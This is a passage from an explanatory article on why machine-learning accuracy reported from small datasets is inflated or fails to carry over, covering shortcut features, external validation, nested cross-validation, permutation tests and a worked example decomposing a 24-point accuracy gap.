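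Pinto Neto and Pinho warn against reading the correlation of −0.22 as evidence that larger samples cause lower accuracy. The correlation is across studies, and larger studies may also use different data or validation methods, or attempt harder tasks. It remained weak after they adjusted for several of these differences, and all the factors together explained only 13% of the variation in accuracy. The same caution applies to the much stronger correlation that Vabalas and colleagues found for autism, which is also across studies.

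The correlation was −0.38 in studies that relied mainly on internal cross-validation and −0.01 in those with a single held-out test set. Pinto Neto and Pinho would expect this difference if cross-validation often inflates scores in small samples, but they treat it as one indication among several.

Another explanation is that small studies have easier data. A team that recruits 40 people at one hospital may get patients of similar age with clear symptoms, all scanned on the same machine, whereas a study of 1,000 people usually combines several hospitals and a wider range of patients. In that case, the small study's accuracy may be correct for patients like its own, and the model really does perform worse on others.

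Flint and colleagues point out that varied data cannot explain their own results, because they drew their small samples at random from the same large dataset. Varoquaux also considers varied data a possible reason for the lower scores of large studies, but found very few direct comparisons. In one of them, on autism, combining data from several sites improved predictions.

### Unfamiliar data and shortcut features

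Even an accurate score describes only data like the test data. Distribution shift means that the new data differ systematically, and a change in the mix of cases is enough to alter accuracy. Suppose a network correctly identifies 90% of patients who have a disease and 70% of those who do not. If a share $\pi$ of the people have the disease, its accuracy is

$$0.9\,\pi + 0.7\,(1-\pi).$$

A network that correctly identifies 90% of ill people and 70% of healthy people is 80% accurate in a study where half the people are ill, but 72% accurate in a clinic where one in ten is. Its accuracy falls because the clinic has a larger share of healthy people, whom it identifies less reliably, even though it has not become worse at recognising either group.

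The loss can be much greater if the network relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the original data but not reliably in other data. Chest X-rays often contain such features. Technicians place a small metal marker in the picture to show left and right, and its style and position can differ between hospitals. If one hospital treats more severely ill patients than another, the marker helps predict who has pneumonia.

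In an invented example, two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, one per patient. Pneumonia is present in 80% of the patients at hospital A and 10% of those at hospital B. A network that ignores the lungs and uses only the marker to label every image from A "pneumonia" and every image from B "healthy" is right in 800 cases from A and 900 from B, which gives it an accuracy of 85%.

| Where someone tests the network | Pneumonia cases | Accuracy | AUC |
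|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 45% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Hospital A only | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Hospital B only | 10% | 90% | 0.50 |
| A new hospital with markers like A's | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |

Within a single hospital, the network produces the same output for every image, so it ranks patients no better than chance. The pooled AUC of 0.85 comes entirely from telling the hospitals apart. A real network would probably also learn something about lungs, so it would do better than chance at a new hospital but could still fall well short of the original score.

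Neither an untouched test set from the same two hospitals nor nested cross-validation would reveal the problem, because the marker predicts pneumonia in those X-rays too. More X-rays from those hospitals would not help either. The 85% is therefore not inflated, and the drop in accuracy at the new hospital is real.

A small dataset makes shortcuts more likely, because accidental links between the label and the machine, the hospital or the date are stronger when there are only a few dozen cases. The training loss does not favour a network that looks at the lungs over one that looks at the marker if both fit the training images. Combining several sources into one dataset can also create shortcuts. Pinto Neto and Pinho are sceptical of classifiers that separate Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and healthy brains with more than 98% accuracy on public scan collections. The origin of these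 scans is poorly documented, and if each group came from a different source, a network could learn to recognise the source instead of the disease.

### Testing on someone else's data

External validation tests a finished model on data from another hospital, group of people or dataset. It can expose a shortcut that fails on the new data, though it will miss one that works in both datasets. It also avoids accuracy inflated by tuning or leakage in the original data, as long as nobody uses the new data to improve the model.

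Researchers seldom test their models on external data. Of the 264 Parkinson's studies, only 20 (7.6%) did so. Among the 252 studies that reported an accuracy, the median was 95.3%, and nearly all of these accuracies came from the data used to develop the model. Researchers attempted external validation for 13.7% of the 153 mental-health applications in a review cited by *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry*.

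Ten of the 20 externally tested Parkinson's models had comparable internal and external scores. Performance fell in eight of them and rose in two.

| Measure | Comparisons | Fell | Rose | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6 | 4 | 2 | From −29.0 to +1.8 points |
| AUC | 3 | 3 | 0 | About −0.07 to −0.20 |
| Balanced accuracy (equal weight for each class) | 1 | 1 | 0 | From about 82% to 38–65% |

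Accuracy fell most, by 29 points, for a brain-imaging model tested on scans from another dataset. A model that used voice recordings dropped from an AUC of 0.98 to 0.78. But a model of electrical brain activity rose from 99.7% to 99.9%, and a network that combined several kinds of data still reached 96.2% on an outside collection.

These ten comparisons do not give a reliable estimate of the usual loss. Teams choose whether to test externally and whether to report both scores, so selection may affect these results too. Some external test sets were small, with 42 scans in one case and 73 in another. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points on 42 scans and 2.6 on 73, so changes of a few points could be due to chance. Pinto Neto and Pinho also chose the most cited studies for each kind of data, so their percentages describe only those studies.

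A model's accuracy can fall in external validation because the original score was inflated or because the new data differ from the original data (distribution shift). If a model scores 95% internally and 75% on another hospital's patients, retesting it on new patients from the original hospital would help distinguish these causes. A score near 75% would suggest that the original score was inflated, while a score near 95% would suggest a difference between the hospitals.

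## How to measure honestly and find the cause

Testing on new examples from the same source would show whether a reported accuracy is inflated, but someone with a few hundred examples can rarely get more. They then have to use the same examples to train the model, choose its settings and score it. Nested cross-validation makes this possible because each example is scored by a model that was trained and tuned without it.

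### Nested cross-validation step by step

With five outer parts, five inner parts and 30 configurations, the procedure is:

1. Divide the examples at random into five outer parts, keeping all examples from one person together.
2. Set one outer part aside and divide the remaining examples into five inner parts in the same way.
3. Train each configuration five times, leaving out a different inner part each time, and average its scores on the parts left out.
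4. Retrain the configuration with the best average on everything except the outer part, then score it on the outer part.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four outer parts and average the five outer scores.

The inner loop makes every choice that depends on the data, including the hyperparameters, the number of epochs and the input features. The outer loop only scores the result.

*RobustModelMaker* (2026) calculates the number of trainings in the inner search as outer parts times inner parts times configurations, which here is 5 × 5 × 30 = 750. The retraining in step 4 adds 5. At two minutes each, 755 trainings take about 25 hours. Buturović ran more than 100,000 trainings on one desktop computer in several weeks, so this procedure is practical for small image networks, though not for large language models.

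Early stopping needs validation examples, and step 4 leaves none. The simplest solution is to fix the number of epochs in the inner loop. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025) instead trains several networks in each outer round, each with its own validation examples, and averages their predictions. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) reports that the choice of validation examples can heavily influence a network's test accuracy.

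The five outer rounds may select different configurations, so the final average estimates how well the whole procedure, including the search, works on a dataset four-fifths the size of the full one, rather than how well any one model works. To get a model to use, the user runs the inner search again on all the examples, which takes another 150 training runs, and then retrains the best configuration.

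The outer score stays unbiased only if nobody uses it to choose between models. If a user runs nested cross-validation for a network and for boosted trees, then reports the higher score, selecting the better result biases that score again. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* notes that the inner loop could also choose between methods, but this would take a great deal of computation.

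### It removes the bias but not the uncertainty

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how much nesting helps. They generated datasets of 40 cases, half in each class, with 6,000 random features, so every model had a true accuracy of 50%. They tuned two simple classifiers, neither a deep network. The best cross-validation accuracy averaged 62.2% for a classifier that compares each case with the class averages, and 58.3% for a support vector machine. In more than a fifth of the datasets, it was over 20 points too high.

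Nested cross-validation put the first classifier's accuracy at 45.8%. Varma and Simon attribute the shortfall from 50% to training on 39 cases instead of 40, but a smaller training set cannot lower accuracy when there is nothing to learn. A more likely cause is that their outer loop left out one case at a time, so the training data held 19 cases from that case's class and 20 from the other. This imbalance can tilt predictions towards the wrong class. Holding out larger groups with equal numbers from each class avoids it.

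An unbiased score can still be far off, and the usual error bars for cross-validation are too narrow, as Varoquaux found. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, explain why for ordinary cross-validation without tuning. For $n$ cases in $K$ parts, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{a_1}{n} + \frac{n/K-1}{n}\,a_2 + \frac{n-n/K}{n}\,a_3,$$

where $a_1$ is the variance of a single case's error, $a_2$ is the covariance between two cases in the same part, and $a_3$ is the covariance between cases in different parts. The usual error bar includes only the first term. The covariances are typically positive because each case serves for both training and testing. In a simulation with 90 cases, 1,000 features and a form of logistic regression, the true variance was 2.65 times the usual estimate. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it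 31% of the time.

Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the model at hand. It may therefore fail to reveal that a particular dataset produced an unusually bad model. With regularisation, the cross-validation estimate tracked the model's own error, but only weakly.

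Their remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but it widens the error bars rather than tuning anything. It repeatedly holds out one part of the data, cross-validates on the rest and compares the two scores. In the 90-case example, it reduced the misses to about 13%. It requires training the model thousands of times. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (Cao and Stringer, 2026) gives a shortcut, but only for certain regression models.

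The random division of the data into parts adds its own variation. Steinert, Ruf and colleagues (2024), in *A refined approach for evaluating small datasets via binary classification*, ran nested cross-validation five times on students' answers to a physics test, using support vector machines. Their score, which was 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, ranged from 0.32 to 0.40 with 515 students, from 0.29 to 0.52 with 50, and from 0.00 to 0.40 with 25. Averaging over repeats removes this variation, but it cannot make up for having sampled only 25 students. *Estimating misclassification error* gives 10 to 30 repeats as the accepted number for cross-validation.

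### Locked test sets and repeated splits

A locked test set is a set of examples that nobody scores until every choice is final. Vabalas and colleagues found that it was as free of bias as nested cross-validation on random data, at every size from 20 to 1,000 cases. A locked test set takes less computation than nested cross-validation but wastes data. The table assumes 500 examples, 30 configurations and 80% accuracy. The standard errors for the last three methods are minimums because they ignore the covariances.

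| Method | Trainings | Examples scored | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked test set of 100, tuned by 5-fold cross-validation | 151 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| Nested cross-validation | 755 | 500 | 1.8 points |
| 20 random splits, new search on each | 620 | Nearly all 500 | 1.8 points |
| 20 random splits, one search reused | 50 | Nearly all 500 | 1.8 points, plus some bias |

A locked test set is better when there are several thousand examples, when the user needs a score for one particular model, or when the test data come from later patients or another hospital. Nested cross-validation is better when there are a few hundred examples and the network trains quickly.

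Repeated splits are most useful for comparing methods. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) reports that 100 splits took 1,070 hours with a new hyperparameter search for each split and 21 hours with one search reused. Reusing the search lets examples that guided the tuning reappear in later test sets, so the faster approach is safer for ranking two methods than for reporting the accuracy of either.

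### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test checks whether a score could have arisen without any link between inputs and labels. The user shuffles the labels at random, repeats the whole procedure, and does this $B$ times. If $b$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$\frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

Golland and Fischl used permutation tests for classifiers trained on small numbers of medical scans, and Ojala and Garriga (2010) note in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* that the tests are widely used in computational biology. Steinert and colleagues advise at least 999 shuffles, although they used 25 to 100 to save time. On artificial data with a weak signal, their average p-value did not fall below 5% until the dataset had about 230 cases.

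With nested cross-validation, 999 shuffles would take about 750,000 trainings, but far fewer shuffles are enough to check the procedure for faults. With two equally common classes, the shuffled scores should average 50%. If they average 67%, as in the earlier example of picking the best epoch separately in each fold, the procedure inflates scores even when there is nothing to learn. A single shuffled score on 100 cases can easily be off by 5 points, but the average of 20 is accurate to a little over one point.

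Whether shuffling the labels reveals a leak depends on how the user shuffles them. Suppose the training and test sets contain EEG segments from the same people. If the user shuffles the labels of individual segments, one person's segments get different labels, so recognising the person no longer helps. The score falls to 50% and the leak goes unnoticed. If the user shuffles labels between people, so that each person's segments still share a label, the leak remains and the score stays high. Neither method detects a feature that gives away the diagnosis, or a hospital's marker on an X-ray, because shuffling also breaks their link with the label.

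### Reporting the search and the variation

A score is hard to compare with another unless both come with the number of configurations tried. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected best validation score after $T$ trials. If a random search produced $N$ scores, sorted from lowest $v_1$ to highest $v_N$, their estimate is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{T} - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{T}\right].$$

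The first power is the chance that all $T$ random draws from the list score $v_i$ or lower, so the bracket is the chance that the best draw is $v_i$. For scores of 62, 64, 66, 70 and 71, the estimate is 66.6 after one trial, 68.5 after two and 70.3 after five. Tang, Lee and colleagues showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because the same trial can be drawn twice. Averaging the higher score from every pair of different trials gives 69.0 for two trials.

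The number of configurations tried can change which method looks better. When Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues sorted film reviews into five grades, logistic regression had the higher expected best validation score with up to 10 trials, but a convolutional network did better with more. For a published question-answering network, they needed 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics processor before they could expect to match the reported score. A user who tries five configurations may fall short only because they tried too few. Of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, only 10% stated the number of trials. The expected best score comes from validation data, so an unbiased test score is also needed.

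The report should also show how much the score varies. Many papers give a standard deviation over random seeds on one fixed split. In the five tasks Bouthillier and colleagues studied, changing a network's random starting values generally produced less than half as much variance as resampling the data. They recommend varying the splits, the seeds and, if possible, the hyperparameter search together.

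More runs do not make the average as precise as $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ suggests, because runs that share data or settings are correlated. If the average correlation between runs is $\rho$, the variance of the average of $k$ runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

With $\sigma = 4$ points, $\rho = 0.3$ and 20 runs, the standard error is 2.3 points instead of 0.9.

To compare two methods, Bouthillier and colleagues run both on the same splits and count how often one beats the other. They accept an improvement if the confidence interval for that rate lies above 50% and reaches past 75%. In simulations, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%.

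### An order for the diagnosis

Once the user has a sound score, they can look for the cause of a shortfall. Measurement error ($S - M$) comes first because it is the easiest to check. The user scores the same method on more examples, for instance by cross-validation, and calculates the standard error. The remaining steps separate inflation ($R - B$) from the parts of the real loss ($B - S$).

| Step | What the user does | What it isolates |
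|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce | Run the published code on the published data | Faults in the user's own version |
| 2. Look for leakage | Remove leaks and test-tuning, then score again | Inflation |
| 3. Compare training and validation accuracy | Check whether the network fits its own examples | Whether the real loss involves underfitting or overfitting |
| 4. Retune | Search for settings on the small dataset | Real loss from unsuited settings |
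| 5. Plot accuracy against $n$ | Train on growing samples, and on published data cut to the user's size | Real loss from scarce data |
| 6. Try a simple model | Score it on the same splits | Real loss particular to the network |
| 7. Change the source | Train on one source and test on the other | Real loss from distribution shift |

A reproduced score can still be inflated, as in the EEG example. If the data are not public, the user can judge the likely inflation only from the size of the test set, the number of trials and the description of the split.

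Comparing the deep network with a simple model can help find the cause. The simple model might be boosted trees for tabular data, or logistic regression on a pretrained network's features for images. If the simple model is more accurate, the deep network's design or training is probably at fault. If both reach about the same accuracy, the labels or the inputs may be limiting them.

Pagés Navarrete (2026), in *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS*, shows the value of changing one thing at a time. He trained a small network on simulated data to find planets from the dimming of their stars. The network had an AUC of 0.97 when tested on confirmed planets and a catalogue of double stars. He then kept the network and the planets but replaced the double stars with signals that experts had first accepted as possible planets and later rejected. The AUC fell to 0.50, the same as guessing.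 Retraining on real rejected signals raised it to 0.80.

The 0.97 was correct for the easier test, so it was not inflated under the definition used here. At least 42% of 145 rejected signals came from another star whose light had mixed with the target's. More tuning may not help with those signals, because the brightness measurements often lack the information needed to tell them from planets.

### An invented case: from 92% to 68%

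The numbers in this example are invented. A paper reports 92% accuracy for a network that sorts skin photographs into two equally common classes, after training on 4,000 photographs and testing on 1,000. A user with 500 photographs, each from a different patient, trains the same network on 400, and it classifies 68 of the other 100 correctly.

The user first runs 5-fold cross-validation on all 500 photographs with the published settings and gets 70% accuracy. The paper's code reproduces the 92% on the paper's data, but it puts photographs of the same patient in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patient gives 86%. The code also picks the best epoch by test score, and using separate validation patients to pick it gives 85%.

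The network reaches only 74% accuracy even on the user's training photographs, so it is underfitting. Training for the published 100 epochs in batches of 128 takes about 3,100 steps on 4,000 photographs but only 310 on 400. Retuning with nested cross-validation raises the score to 76%. The user then retunes the network on 400 of the paper's photographs and gets 80% on the paper's test patients. The results, ordered from highest accuracy to lowest, account for the full 24-point gap.

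| Experiment | Accuracy | Cause of the drop | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 92% | | |
| Published data, split by patient | 86% | Leakage | 6 |
| Epoch no longer chosen on the test set | 85% | Test-tuning | 1 |
| Published data cut to 400 photographs, retuned | 80% | Scarce data | 5 |
| User's photographs, retuned | 76% | Different data | 4 |
| User's photographs, published settings | 70% | Unsuited settings | 6 |
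| User's first test set | 68% | Measurement error | 2 |

Inflation accounts for 7 points of the gap, real loss for 15 and measurement error for 2. The user has already regained 6 points by retuning and might regain some of the 5 lost to scarce data by collecting more photographs.

Logistic regression on pretrained features scores 75%, so the network's design is probably not the problem. When trained on 400 of the paper's photographs, the network scores only 65% on the user's photographs, compared with 76% when trained on the user's own, so the two collections must differ in kind, not just in difficulty. This 11-point gap is a reason not to use the published model unchanged, but it is not part of the shortfall, because the user trained on their own photographs.

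The split between scarce data and unsuited settings depends on the order of the experiments. Suppose the user had cut the paper's data to 400 photographs without retuning and got 72%. Scarce data would then seem to account for 13 points of the loss (85 − 72), different data for 2 (72 − 70), and the settings for none. Both accounts are correct, because the published settings suit 4,000 photographs and fail only on a few hundred, so part of the loss comes from combining those settings with scarce data. Leakage and tuning on the test set can overlap in the same way, because tuning can add little to a score that leakage has pushed near 100%.

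Some of the smaller entries could also be due to chance. The 68% has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the 2 points of measurement error are only a rough estimate. The 4 points attributed to different data come from comparing scores on two separate sets of photographs, and their standard error is about 2.3 points. The 6 points from retuning are more certain because both networks classified the same 500 photographs. If exactly one network was right on a fifth of the photographs, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points.
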